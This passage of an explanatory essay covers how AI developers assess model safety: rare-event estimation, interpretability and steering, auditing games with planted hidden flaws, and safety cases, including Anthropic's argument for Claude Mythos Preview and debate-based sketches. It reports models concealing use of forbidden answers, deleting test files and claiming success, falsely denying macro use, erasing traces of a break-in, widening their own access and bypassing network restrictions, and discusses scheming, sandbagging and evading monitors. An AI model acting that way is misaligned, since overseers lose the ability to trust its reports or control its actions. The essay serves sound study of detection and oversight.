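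The result was somewhat discouraging for safety because the more accurate approach relies on finding triggering inputs. Dalrymple and colleagues note that someone can plant a flaw in a model that is as hard to find without the trigger as a code is to break. An importance sampler, like red-teamers, would probably miss such a flaw because it wouldn't know the trigger.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) identifies problems with both approaches. For the rarest outputs, importance sampling often finds no triggering input and estimates a probability of zero, which is the most dangerous error a developer could make. Activation extrapolation transforms the model's internal activity so that its components are uncorrelated, then treats them as independent, although uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. In practice, this mainly makes rare events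 seem more common than they are.

The paper proposes breaking a rare event into a series of more common ones. Suppose one input in ten brings a model to a first level of closeness to the bad output, one in ten of those brings it to a second level, and so on. After nine levels, the estimated probability is one in a billion, though the researchers never had to observe anything rarer than one in ten at any step. The paper also introduces a scoring rule that accounts for the different consequences of underestimates, which miss real failures, and overestimates, which waste effort on false alarms.

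All these methods require someone to specify both the unwanted output and the inputs the model will receive. Wu and Hilton could do so because they were predicting one word fragment in a known kind of text. The coding agent's developer would have to define "uses a password without permission" over thousands of steps and describe the jobs that customers will send.

### What learning theory predicts

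Learning theory is the branch of mathematics that studies what a system can learn from examples. Its best-known results concern generalisation, and a simple one shows what they can and can't do. Suppose training picks one model out of *N* possible models, using *n* independent examples. With 95 per cent probability, the model's error rate on new examples from the same source will exceed its error rate on the training examples by no more than

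√((ln *N* + 3) / 2*n*).

If training can choose among only 1,000 models and uses a million examples, the two rates will differ by at most about 0.2 percentage points. But a network with a billion parameters, each stored in 16 bits, has 2 to the power 16 billion possible versions. With the same million examples, the formula gives a limit of about 74, which is useless because an error rate can't be higher than 1. Large networks often do well on new examples anyway, so researchers look for tighter limits, for instance by studying whether training favours simple solutions among the many that fit the data.

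Even a very tight limit would not settle whether to release the agent. It would apply only to new jobs from the same source as the training jobs, and customers' jobs come from a different source. It would also limit only the average error, which hardly changes if the agent does something disastrous once in ten million jobs. Dalrymple and colleagues note that learning theory usually deals with narrow measures of performance, whereas safety in open-ended settings needs much broader specifications.

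A limit on the error rate also cannot distinguish between two rules that fit the training equally well, such as always respecting permissions and respecting them only when somebody is watching. Santos-Grueiro showed that tests may not distinguish between them either. A theory could help by showing that one of the rules is much harder for training to produce. In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues hoped that a rigorous account of how deep networks generalise might let developers extrapolate from limited tests to wider use. OpenAI's Pachocki still saw no satisfactory account in September 2026. ARIA lists a project on learning-theoretic AI safety, led by Vanessa Kosoy, among the theoretical work it funds.

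### Can AI systems develop the theory?

If people cannot develop a theory in time, AI systems might do it for them. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines this idea in a 2025 essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* He focuses on AI that can safely do every part of alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He argues that building such a system should be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, and that the system could then do much of the remaining work far faster than people.

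Somebody would still have to judge the results, and Carlsmith thinks how hard this is depends on the kind of research. Some research tries to improve a number, such as the speed of a program, and anyone can see whether the number went up. In what he calls normal science, researchers check whether a hypothesis fits the data and makes new, testable predictions. He includes mathematics in this category because mathematicians can check proofs reliably. In conceptual research, which includes philosophy and forecasts of the distant future, people have little to go on except thinking about the question and have a much poorer record of reaching agreement.

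A theory of alignment would involve both normal science and conceptual research. AI systems could write proofs for a small program to check, and they could propose accounts of generalisation for researchers to test on existing models. But it is largely a conceptual question whether a specification captures what people mean by harm, or whether findings about weak systems will hold for a system that could take over. Ammann expects that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the specifications and assumptions behind them will need the most careful checking. Thousands of correct proofs about the coding agent would be of little use if they all relied on a poor definition of permission.

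Carlsmith describes two ways to judge research that people can't easily check. One is to examine the work itself with help from other AI systems, for example by having them debate its merits. He doubts that this can always make up for a large gap in knowledge. For instance, it seems hard to help ordinary crowd workers evaluate new ideas in string theory.

The other is to examine the system that did the work. If its research is reliably good on questions people can check, they may have reason to trust it on questions they cannot. But a developer would then be accepting a theory of generalisation because it trusted the AI that wrote it to generalise well. Carlsmith is more optimistic. He thinks experiments on behaviour can be extremely powerful evidence here, even without much insight into the system's internals, provided the system is not scheming (deliberately working against its developers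 to gain power).

A scheming system could sabotage its research or hold back its best ideas, and it might do so only in areas where people are least able to notice. Good work elsewhere would then be weak evidence that its work in those areas was honest. Carlsmith thinks developers could get good alignment research even from a scheming system, but he finds the prospect "quite scary" and thinks they would probably need very good ways of checking the work itself.

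Carlsmith therefore suggests starting with experimental research, which people can check fairly well. Developers could use large numbers of AI systems as researchers to improve methods for detecting scheming, looking inside models and supervising work that people do not fully understand. They could then use those methods to judge conceptual work. He thinks this has a real chance of success, but only if developers invest enough staff and computing power and slow the growth of capabilities enough to leave time for it.

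The plan is more promising for a theory about the next coding agent than for one about a superintelligence. Researchers could use an AI-written theory to predict how the next agent will behave in situations it was not trained on, then run the agent and check the predictions. They cannot safely run that test on a system that could defeat them, so they would have to judge that part of the theory by its reasoning and by its record with weaker systems.

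## Can evidence from inside the model take the place of a theory?

A developer releases one model at a time, so it may not need a general theory if it understands that model well enough. The company with the coding agent would need to know only how this agent works, not how all such agents generalise.

In *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* (2023), the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger proposed a safety standard that checks for this kind of understanding. He trusts behavioural tests to measure what a model can do, because training the model directly on a difficult task will usually bring out any ability it was hiding. But training does not expose a model that only pretends to be aligned, since such a model already scores well for its behaviour. In a follow-up, *When can we trust model evaluations?*, he repeated that evaluators will probably need more than behavioural tests to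 judge alignment.

Hubinger thinks it may be harder to catch a deceptive model than to avoid training one. A tester has to detect deception in a capable model that is trying to hide it, whereas a good training process might never produce such a model. If "safe" came to mean passing behavioural tests, developers would have little reason to make their training less likely to produce deceptive models. He would have evaluators ask developers what sort of model they got and why, and demand more understanding as models become more capable. He would also keep red-teaming, partly because it might find the first deceptive model, which researchers could then study.

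### What counts as understanding

Hubinger did not know how a developer could prove that it understands a model, and called this a critical open problem. He wanted a standard that was strict enough to catch dangerous failures and that developers could meet by any method, but the obvious candidates all had faults.

Evaluators could ask a developer to predict how its model will behave on new tasks, but accurate predictions would not show that the developer understands the model. For example, a developer could predict a coding agent's behaviour quite well by training a similar agent and watching what it does. Predictions that are accurate on ordinary tasks may also fail in the rare situation in which a deceptive model would misbehave, and testers may be unable to create that situation.

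Causal scrubbing is a more technical candidate. Researchers state which parts of a network's computation matter for some behaviour, scramble the rest, and check whether the behaviour survives. An explanation that names the whole network would always pass this test. A reader from the non-profit Redwood Research replied that the organisation was trying to close this loophole by penalising large explanations and letting an adversary search for important parts that the explanation had left out.

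In later comments, Hubinger suggested that developers could limit themselves to fixing a fault by removing examples from the training data. Developers can often train a fault away by adding corrections, but they must know where the fault came from to remove the right examples. He admitted that retraining a large model each time would cost too much. Another option was to require developers to explain exactly why every past failure occurred, which might be enough as long as they can still recover from failures.

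### Reading and changing a model's activity

As a model processes text, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for each word fragment. White-box methods look for patterns in these activations.

A probe detects one chosen pattern in a model's activations. For test recognition, the pattern can be a list, *w*, of the average differences between the model's activations on test prompts and on a matched set of other prompts, as in the experiment by Heidari and colleagues. The probe multiplies each entry of *w* by the matching entry in a new list of activations, *a*, and adds up the results. A high total means that the model's activity resembles its activity on the test prompts.

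With feature analysis, researchers do not have to choose the pattern in advance. As Amodei explains in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), most single neurons respond to a jumble of unrelated concepts, because a model represents more concepts than it has neurons. Researchers therefore train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the activations as a sum of patterns:

*a* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + *f*₃*d*₃ + …

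Each *d* is a pattern from a fixed list, and nearly all the *f*s are zero for any given piece of text. Researchers call these patterns features and name each one after the kind of text that activates it most strongly. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in its model Claude 3 Sonnet, though Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more.

The pattern that a probe or feature picks out can be active without affecting what the model does. Researchers test whether it has an effect by steering, which means adding a multiple of the pattern to the activations, or subtracting it, and observing how the model's behaviour changes. When Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model kept bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

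Anthropic also uses an activation verbalizer, a language model trained to describe activations in words. Its descriptions are easy to read but may include invented details, so Anthropic gives them weight mainly when the same idea recurs in them.

### Claude Mythos Preview from the inside

Anthropic used all these methods on early versions of Mythos Preview. Some of the evidence mostly confirmed what was already clear from the model's written reasoning. In one session, the model was told not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. It wrote a search that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. No worrying features were active while it wrote the search, which suggests an accident. Once the answer appeared, features associated with cheating became active. The model submitted the answer without disclosing where it came from and widened its margin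 of error to avoid suspicion. But it wrote in its reasoning that the margin should look "tight but not implausibly tight", so anyone reading that could have caught it.

In other cases the model's words revealed less. When asked to do a task without macros, the model used them anyway and wrote in its program that it had used none. It never mentioned that anyone might check its work, but the verbalizer's descriptions included "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics".

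In another task, the model deleted a test file despite instructions not to modify such files, then reported success. The verbalizer's output referred to a grader across about a tenth of the text, but Anthropic found no feature for a grader. It suspects that its autoencoder was too small to have learned one. A developer therefore cannot conclude from the absence of a warning feature that nothing is wrong. Anthropic also did not test whether this hidden attention to a grader affected the model's behavior.

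White-box evidence added more about whether the model recognised tests. Anthropic applied the verbalizer to simulated scenarios, leaving out any that openly mentioned evaluation. It found signs that the model recognised a test in 7.6 per cent of the model's turns, mostly unmentioned in the model's words, and ambiguous signs in another 9.4 per cent. About 29 per cent of conversations contained some unspoken recognition. Anthropic found only seven such turns among about 2,700 from its staff's real coding sessions. In one scenario, a user of an illegal marketplace asked the model to buy weapons-grade uranium. The model refused and wrote about the dangers of nuclear proliferation, while the verbalizer's output described a safety evaluation. A separate probe agreed only weakly with the verbalizer, so these percentages are rough.

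The model misbehaved moderately more often when Anthropic suppressed its internal signals of being tested, as Opus 4.6 had. But it still misbehaved less often than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without suppression, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. This is fairly reassuring, and Anthropic could not have learned it from ordinary test scores.

Steering also showed how easy it is to misread a feature. In a session where the model hunted for access keys, a feature for "unsafe and risky code" was active. Strengthening it made the model stop and refuse, when one might have expected more hunting. Weakening it also reduced the hunting, because the model then did its task in ordinary ways. Adding patterns associated with calm made destructive actions more likely, apparently because the model deliberated less. Anthropic had not expected this. A developer that understood its model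 as well as Hubinger wants would have predicted such results.

White-box evidence did not decide the model's release. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general use largely because of its hacking ability.

### Searching for planted flaws

Researchers can measure how well such tools work with an auditing game, in which one team trains a model to have a hidden flaw and other teams try to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit faults in how its answers were scored and to conceal this. Three of four teams discovered the behavior, and Amodei writes that some of them used white-box tools productively. One flaw and four teams are too few to estimate a detection rate reliably, and people who have learned what the flaw is cannot be tested on the same model again.

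Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, replaced the human teams with an AI investigator so that they could repeat the game thousands of times. They planted 14 flaws in Meta's Llama 3.3. One was a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another was a habit of writing programs that pass particular tests without solving the problem. They planted each flaw in two ways, by training on conversations that displayed it or on invented documents that described it. They also used two methods, one more effective than the other, to train the models not to confess. This gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model, made ten guesses about its flaw, and succeeded if any guess was right.

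The investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs with only a chat interface and 58.0 per cent with the best tool. That tool used a second AI to write many raw text passages for the model to continue outside the usual chat format, where the model might reveal things it had learned to hide. No white-box tool did as well. The investigator averaged 46.9 per cent with white-box tools and 40.2 per cent with chat alone on models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession. White-box tools made its results slightly worse on models given the stronger training.

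Sometimes the investigator had the right clue but failed to use it. For the model that faked solutions to programming problems, feature analysis turned up features about competitive programming, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and coding and never tried the kind of task that would have exposed the flaw. Steering the models towards honesty reduced the investigator's success rate to 22.3 per cent, because the models often confessed to faults they did not have. Features did help with one model, which was biased against AI regulation. They raised the investigator's successes from one in 16 runs to eight, but two of the prompting tools raised them to 15.

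White-box tools may matter more for other flaws. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an auditing game in which testers who saw only the outputs could not identify models that deliberately underperformed.

The detection rate in these games estimates a test's sensitivity, which determines how far a clean result should lower a developer's suspicion of a flaw. The best tool found 86.6 per cent of flaws in the easiest kind of model, while the average across all tools for the hardest kind was 22.2 per cent. If the prior probability of a flaw were 10 per cent, a clean audit would reduce it to about 1.5 per cent at the higher sensitivity but only to about 8 per cent at the lower. To know which sensitivity to assume, the developer would have to know which kind of model its own resembled.

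Sensitivity also depends on the flaw. With chat alone, the investigator detected an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of deferring to mistaken users in only 17. When it also had transcripts from Petri, the simulation tool, it detected the concern for animal welfare in 37 runs and the deference in 41. Repeating one audit would therefore mostly find the same flaws, and a developer would gain more by combining different tools. AuditBench does not measure false alarms, because every model had a planted flaw and the investigator always had to make ten guesses.

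Natural flaws could be harder to find than planted ones. Training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small and fairly readable part of its network, but a flaw that develops during ordinary training may be more spread out. For example, many of Mythos Preview's reckless habits were already present before Anthropic trained it to be an assistant. Natural flaws could also be easier to find, because the AuditBench models were specially trained not to confess to theirs. Sheshadri and colleagues do not know which of their models best resemble future systems, so they recommend testing tools on many kinds of model.

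### How reliable could these methods become?

Amodei hopes for an "MRI for AI", a scan that would probably reveal a wide range of problems in a model, including tendencies to lie or seek power. In 2025 he said he would bet strongly that it would exist within five to ten years. Anthropic's goal was to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. He worried that extremely capable AI might arrive first, and called it basically unacceptable for people to know nothing about how such systems work.

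He argues that behaviour is poor evidence about deceit, just as asking people whether they are terrorists is a poor way to find them. He wrote that nobody yet had solid evidence of deception in real use, because researchers could not catch a model "red-handed" having deceitful thoughts. The Mythos Preview cover-ups come close to such a case. In one real coding session, features for concealment were active while the model wrote code that would erase the traces of a break-in to protected files.

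Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the internals of models, once believed that such work could lead to highly reliable safeguards. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he explains why he changed his mind. He thinks people who hold his earlier view are right to distrust a model's behaviour, but they don't hold white-box methods, which examine its internals, to the same standard. A developer may find evidence of deception but can hardly prove that there is none, because it might have missed something. Without a major breakthrough, Nanda expects neither white-box nor behavioural methods to be highly reliable for superintelligence, by which he means perhaps a 99.9 per cent chance of preventing a catastrophe. He is unsure, though, what large numbers of AI researchers might discover.

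One reader suggested that if researchers understood 99.9 per cent of a model, they could avoid the problem by running only that part. Another replied that explanations so far had accounted for at most about 20 to 50 per cent of even the tiny parts of a model they covered. A third thought developers needed to know only whether deception was rising or falling from one model to the next. This is much easier, but it requires a measure that is comparable across generations. Nanda told a reader he would be "shocked" if probes gave more than 99 per cent confidence in unfamiliar situations on new generations of models.

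Another comment gives a reason to value white-box methods more than the AuditBench results suggest. Companies put far more effort into making their models sound friendly than researchers do with models that have planted flaws. What a company's model says may therefore be less trustworthy than what a model with planted flaws says, and its activations may be more useful by comparison. This is plausible, but nobody has measured it.

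Amodei and Nanda disagree less than the titles of their pieces suggest. Amodei writes that every advance helps, and Nanda wants white-box methods in a "portfolio" of imperfect defences because they may catch what other methods miss. Nanda acknowledges that he first took Amodei to be claiming that white-box methods were the only reliable path, which Amodei does not quite say. They differ mainly on whether looking inside a model could ever justify high confidence.

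Nanda's team has since lowered its ambitions. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), he describes how the team moved from trying to reverse-engineer models completely to doing work it can check on today's models. One of his examples is Anthropic's research on Claude Sonnet's ability to recognise tests, where simple steering worked better than more complex methods. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team's account of the change, recommends trying the simplest methods first and developing new ones only when those fail. Nanda told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that he had become "a big convert to probes".

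AuditBench, which Anthropic researchers helped to write, gives little sign that the company is close to meeting its 2027 goal. Even with the best tool, the investigator failed in 42 per cent of runs, although a more capable investigator might do better.

### Closer to testing than to theory

White-box evidence can distinguish some models that behavioural tests cannot. Santos-Grueiro's two agents behave identically in every test, though one always respects its permissions and the other respects them only during tests. If their activations differ, researchers could tell the agents apart by measuring that difference.

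However, testers would need to know which difference to look for. Researchers build a probe for test recognition from examples they chose, and they have to assume that the same pattern will mean the same thing when the model is working for customers. This is an assumption about generalisation, so white-box evidence is a form of testing. It lets testers observe much more, but they still extrapolate from the cases they have measured.

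Evidence from inside the model would become part of a theory if researchers could use it to predict behaviour in new situations. Anthropic tried to explain how the later stages of training had changed Mythos Preview's misbehaviour, but found it hard to link the changes to particular features. A feature's effect on behaviour often changed as training went on, so what researchers learn about one version may not hold for the next. In some cases Anthropic had more success simply searching the training data for phrases or commands from the bad behaviour. These searches found examples that had directly reinforced that behaviour, the kind of knowledge a developer would need to pass Hubinger's test of removing data.

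The company could use white-box evidence on its coding agent in a similar way. It could build a probe from cases in which the agent exceeded its permissions, run the probe on a wide range of new jobs, and use the results to write down the kinds of job on which it expects the agent to do so again. If those predictions held up with the first few customers, and again with the next version of the agent, the company would have some reason to rely on the probe for jobs it had not tried. If they failed, the company would have learned that the probe measures something other than the tendency to break rules, before many customers depended on the agent.

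## How does a safety case combine test results with theory?

The company now has several kinds of evidence about its coding agent, including clean trial jobs, a probe's predictions that can be compared with what the agent did, and tests of the backups that would limit any damage. To decide on release, the company has to connect this evidence to the harm it is worried about, and a safety case sets out that connection in writing.

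The case starts with a claim, for example that the agent will permanently destroy a customer's data in no more than one in a million jobs. An argument divides the claim into smaller ones and explains why the main claim follows from them. Evidence, such as test results, supports the smaller claims. If the argument needs something that the evidence does not establish, the company lists it as an assumption. Engineers often draw the case as a tree, with the main claim at the top.

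In this example, the company could argue that a customer loses data permanently only if the agent wrongly deletes it and the backup also fails. Suppose the agent wrongly deleted nothing in 30,000 independent trial jobs, and engineers restored 300 backups without a failure. By the rule of three, the agent wrongly deletes data in at most one job in 10,000, and a backup fails at most one time in 100. Multiplying the two gives permanent data loss in at most one job in a million.

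The multiplication is valid only if the two failures are independent. If the agent's mistakes also tend to wipe the backup, the limit returns to one in 10,000. The company must also assume that customers' jobs resemble the trial jobs, and that the agent does not behave better when it recognises a trial. The company needs a different kind of evidence, or some theory of how the agent generalises, to support either assumption.

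### From nuclear plants to AI models

Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). They later spread to aviation, railways, carmaking, hospitals and the construction of high-rise flats. Regulators who use safety cases set a goal and leave each operator to show how it will meet that goal, instead of giving every operator the same rules. This suits industries in which no two plants or aircraft are quite alike.

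In 2024, *Safety cases for frontier AI* argued that the developers of the most capable models should likewise be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, meaning that it does not pose an unacceptable risk. The UK's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research topic that year, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have mentioned them in their safety policies.

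Feakins and two co-authors, who work on safety engineering at the University of York, think AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but left out much of the method.

Their main complaint is that AI developers tend to start the safety argument once the model is finished, and to argue that it is safe because tests found nothing wrong. In other industries, the safety case begins with the first designs and continues until the system goes out of service. An airliner, for example, is safe to fly because its engineers made careful choices throughout its development, not merely because the test aircraft didn't crash. On this view, the coding agent's developer should have started its safety case before training, when it was deciding which behaviour to reward and whether to build a model whose written reasoning people could follow.

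Feakins and colleagues also find gaps in the arguments themselves. In one published framework, the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why that evidence is enough. Such an argument is needed to extend test results to situations nobody has tested. They also object to a suggestion that a developer's organisation and culture matter only in arguments about less capable systems. They expect these to matter more as systems become more capable and harder to understand.

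A safety case should begin early, though an early start would help AI developers less than it helps aircraft engineers. An engineer who thickens a wing spar can calculate the effect on the wing's strength. An AI developer can record a change to the training rewards and the reason for it, but has no comparable way to work out how the finished model will behave.

### Anthropic's argument for Claude Mythos Preview

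Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview has the main features of a safety case. It concludes that the overall risk is "very low, but higher than for previous models". This is the risk that the model, acting on its own, misuses its access inside an organisation in a way that makes a later catastrophe much more likely, for example by altering the results of safety research. Anthropic leaves out honest mistakes and deliberate misuse by people. It also leaves out harm through outside use, because only a small set of customers had access.

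Anthropic couldn't argue that the model had no opportunity to do harm, since its staff were already using it heavily for programming and research. Instead, it reasoned that the model must attempt something harmful and the attempt must succeed. In symbols,

*P*(harm) = *P*(attempt) × *P*(success, given an attempt).

Evidence about alignment is meant to show that the first factor is small, and evidence about monitoring and security is meant to show the same for the second. The table lists the main premises and how well Anthropic's evidence supports them.

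| Premise | Status | If it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier Claude models had no dangerous hidden goals | Inferred from a lack of warning signs in use | Experience with them no longer counts in the new model's favour |
| Mythos Preview is like them in the ways that matter | Assumed, with some support | The same |
| Training did not teach dangerous behaviour | Partly measured | An attempt becomes more likely |
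| The model cannot hide its aims well enough to defeat the tests | Inferred from tests of its abilities | Both factors may be much larger than they seem |
| The alignment assessment gives a fair picture of the model | Measured in tests and early use, inferred elsewhere | An attempt becomes more likely |
| Monitoring and security would stop most attempts | Partly measured | An attempt is more likely to succeed |

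The premise about earlier models depends on the premise about hiding. Anthropic believes those models could not have concealed a consistent set of bad aims across so much use, so it would have seen signs of any. It finds it very unlikely that any model up to the level of Claude Opus 4.6 had such aims but behaved well for months after release to avoid any risk of getting caught, because it would expect some clumsier failures to have come first. This is Kulveit's continuity argument. Anthropic gave it less weight than before because the jump in capability to Mythos Preview was larger than between earlier releases.

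Anthropic had also tried to produce misaligned models on purpose. Small changes to its normal training did not readily produce a model with coherent or subtle bad aims. But those experiments used Claude Sonnet 4 models, which are much less capable, and Anthropic says this greatly limits how far it trusts the result.

The premise about training shows most clearly where measurement stops. Anthropic lists several ways in which training could go wrong:

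- it could reward a bad behaviour directly;
- it could reward a minor fault that grows into a more serious one;
- a bad habit from the first stage of training could survive the later stages (Anthropic thinks this is why Claude models have resorted to blackmail);
- many examples, each harmless, could together teach the wrong lesson;
- the model could reason its way to deceiving its trainers and produce good-looking behaviour on purpose.

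Staff can look for the first two in the training tasks and the model's responses to them. They checked the tasks before training and fixed many faults. They also looked for tasks that would reward a model for gaining power or influence, and found none that scored highly. Anthropic knows that some faults got through this screening, but has not measured how many. During training, monitors saw the model widen its own access when something blocked it, though they saw no clear sign of unexpected, coherent goals.

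Screening helps much less with the other three. For surviving habits and wrong lessons, Anthropic writes that it sees no reason to expect the resulting behaviour to be coherent, strategic or hidden, and so does not expect it to do serious harm at current levels of capability. This is a small theory of how training generalises, and it may well be right, but Anthropic's confidence in it comes more from judgement than from any test. For deliberate deception, the argument again depends on limits to what the model can hide.

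Anthropic looked at several abilities that would help a model act covertly, including reasoning without writing the steps down, keeping secrets, and deliberately doing badly on tests. It uses these findings in both halves of its argument, so an error in them would weaken both. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one model in 100 would attempt sabotage and that monitoring would miss one attempt in 100. The risk of successful sabotage is then one in 10,000. If a tenth of the models that would attempt sabotage could evade monitoring completely, the chance that an attempt succeeds would rise from 1 per cent to about 11 per cent, and the total risk would be about eleven times higher. The models that could evade monitoring would also be the most likely to pass the alignment assessment.

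The conclusion is reasonable for Mythos Preview mainly because Anthropic caught early versions misbehaving, and the misbehaviour suggests a model trying to finish its task rather than follow a long-term plan. The same argument would be weaker for a model that was better at hiding its behaviour. Anthropic accepts a similar limit. It found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security, and thinks they did not pose a significant risk in this case, but that the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models.

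Three days after publication, Anthropic corrected the document to say that it had red-teamed one key component of its monitoring system, not the whole system. It also clarified that some of its statements about risk applied only to failures like those it had already found in Mythos Preview, not to every future alignment problem. Both corrections narrowed its claims, and a reader could see exactly which parts of the argument they affected.

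### A case that leans on theory

Anthropic's argument would fail for a model that could reliably deceive the people assessing it. *An Alignment Safety Case Sketch Based on Debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes what a developer might argue instead. Its example is an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by reporting false results. The developer trains the system to be honest using debate, in which one AI system answers a question, another attacks the answer, and a person judges which is right.

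Debate can help a judge who can't check the whole answer. Suppose a system gives the total of 1,024 numbers, and its opponent thinks the total is wrong. The opponent asks for the total of each half. If the overall total is wrong, either the two halves don't add up to it, which the judge can check, or at least one half is wrong, and the opponent asks for that half to be split again. After ten rounds, the dispute is about a single number, which the judge can look up. A competent opponent can therefore defeat a false answer even though the judge checks only one number and a few additions.

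Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved a much more general result in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). A judge who can do only a limited amount of work, and who hears from one adviser, can confirm answers that have a short proof. If two perfect players debate, the same judge can settle any question that a computer could answer with a limited amount of memory, however long the computer would take. (In the language of complexity theory, the judge goes from NP to PSPACE.)

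The safety case needs four claims, and the theorem supports only part of one:

| Claim | Main support | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| The system has become good at the debate game | Experiments during training | Whether it is avoiding good moves so that training cannot reinforce them |
| A system that is good at the game is mostly honest | Theorems about debate | Whether they hold for human judges and real research questions |
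| It stays honest while people use it | Continued training, supported by learning theory and checks in use | Whether training can correct it quickly enough |
| The work can tolerate some dishonest answers | Knowledge of how the company uses the system | Which tasks are safe in this sense |

The second claim is the hardest to carry over from mathematics to a real company. In the example with numbers, the opponent can find the false half because it can do the sums. In a real argument, a dishonest system might break a question into so many steps that its opponent can tell that one is wrong but not which one. Researchers have designed versions of the game to deal with this, but their proofs need further assumptions about the arguments. Training may also teach the system to exploit the human judges' consistent mistakes, as Wentworth warned.

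In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) had language models debate opposing answers to questions about a story that the judges couldn't read. Human judges were right 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without a debate. This is encouraging, but the judges' only disadvantage was missing information. A person overseeing a system that is better at research than they are may have all the information and still not understand it.

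The fourth claim limits how much the developer has to prove. A system that gives 10,000 answers, 1 per cent of them dishonest, gives 100 dishonest answers. The developer can accept that if each one does little damage and researchers repeat important experiments. The same rate is unacceptable if a single false answer, such as one about whether the next model is safe, could lead to disaster, since a system trying to do harm would save its dishonesty for that question.

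The sketch does not yet support a release, and Buhl and colleagues present it as a list of problems that researchers would have to solve first. It is still useful because it breaks the vague demand for a theory of alignment into parts that people can work on separately. For example, a mathematician can try to strengthen the theorem about debate without knowing how a particular company checks its research.

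### OpenAI's safety cases for training

OpenAI has started to ask for a written argument while a model is still in training, which is closer to what the York researchers want. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Eight days earlier, one of OpenAI's models had bypassed network restrictions during training. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, IT之家 reports.

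Ideally, this documentation would amount to a full safety case. OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make such cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of AI capability. Engineers designing a new airliner can reuse most of the argument for the last one because the same laws of physics apply, but OpenAI cannot be sure how much of the argument for one model will still apply to the next.

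The Indian Express points out that the guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not internal or external deployment. Under them, developers should avoid rewarding models for shortcuts, contain the models, and monitor them closely enough to pause a run before it does harm. Developers should also keep records of an agent's actions that nobody can alter. These records matter because a safety case needs trustworthy evidence, and an early version of Mythos Preview had kept its own edits out of a change history.

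By then OpenAI also had a later checkpoint. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the company had introduced a mandatory alignment evaluation for GPT-6 Astra before wider internal use. Passing it would be one piece of evidence in a safety case.

In November, OpenAI described safety cases as part of its practice. According to IT之家, the process requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. OpenAI accepts that this slows its releases but says it can go ahead with more confidence. It also concluded from the Hugging Face break-in that it cannot rely on isolation alone to contain a very capable model. It now has a system that can stop a model's further output within 35 seconds of an instruction. A developer can measure that delay by testing the system, but needs separate evidence that somebody will notice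 the problem and give the instruction in time.

### Declaring an assumption and justifying it

In *Declare and Justify* (2024), Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of MIRI argue that any regulation based on evaluations should require developers to both state and justify the assumptions behind their tests. (Peter Barnett is not the Barnett who criticised Yudkowsky and Soares.) They identify several such assumptions, including that testers have thought of the important threats, that the test tasks are a good substitute for the real danger, and that testers have brought out everything the model can do. Predictions about future models require further assumptions.

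Barnett and Thiergart think developers cannot currently justify many of these assumptions. They conclude that a developer should halt if its tests show unacceptable danger, or if it cannot adequately justify the assumptions behind a reassuring result.

A strict reading of "adequate" would stop nearly all development, because nobody can prove that they have thought of every important threat. A more workable reading would ask for better reasons as the possible harm grows. The coding agent's developer could support its assumption about backups by having engineers try to make the agent destroy one. Anthropic's expectation that bad habits from early training won't be strategic is harder to support, and an error there would do more harm.

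### Can a safety case make weak evidence look strong?

A long safety case full of diagrams can make people more confident than its evidence justifies. Its writers usually want the system approved, and they may look for facts that support approval and stop when they have enough. Safety engineers call the result "paper safety".

Flaws in a safety case have led to deaths. On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of an official inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and had missed the key dangers. The people responsible had treated it largely as paperwork because they assumed that an aircraft with some 30 years of service behind it was safe anyway. An AI developer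 could make the same mistake with a good record from earlier models, and that record would be much shorter.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has argued that safety cases harm how people think about risk, and that developers should focus on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of gathering evidence about risk throughout a system's life. They add that their field has argued for decades about cases written once and left on a shelf. Both points can be true. A company that asks its staff to show that the agent is safe will probably get a more one-sided document than one that asks them how dangerous it is and then decides.

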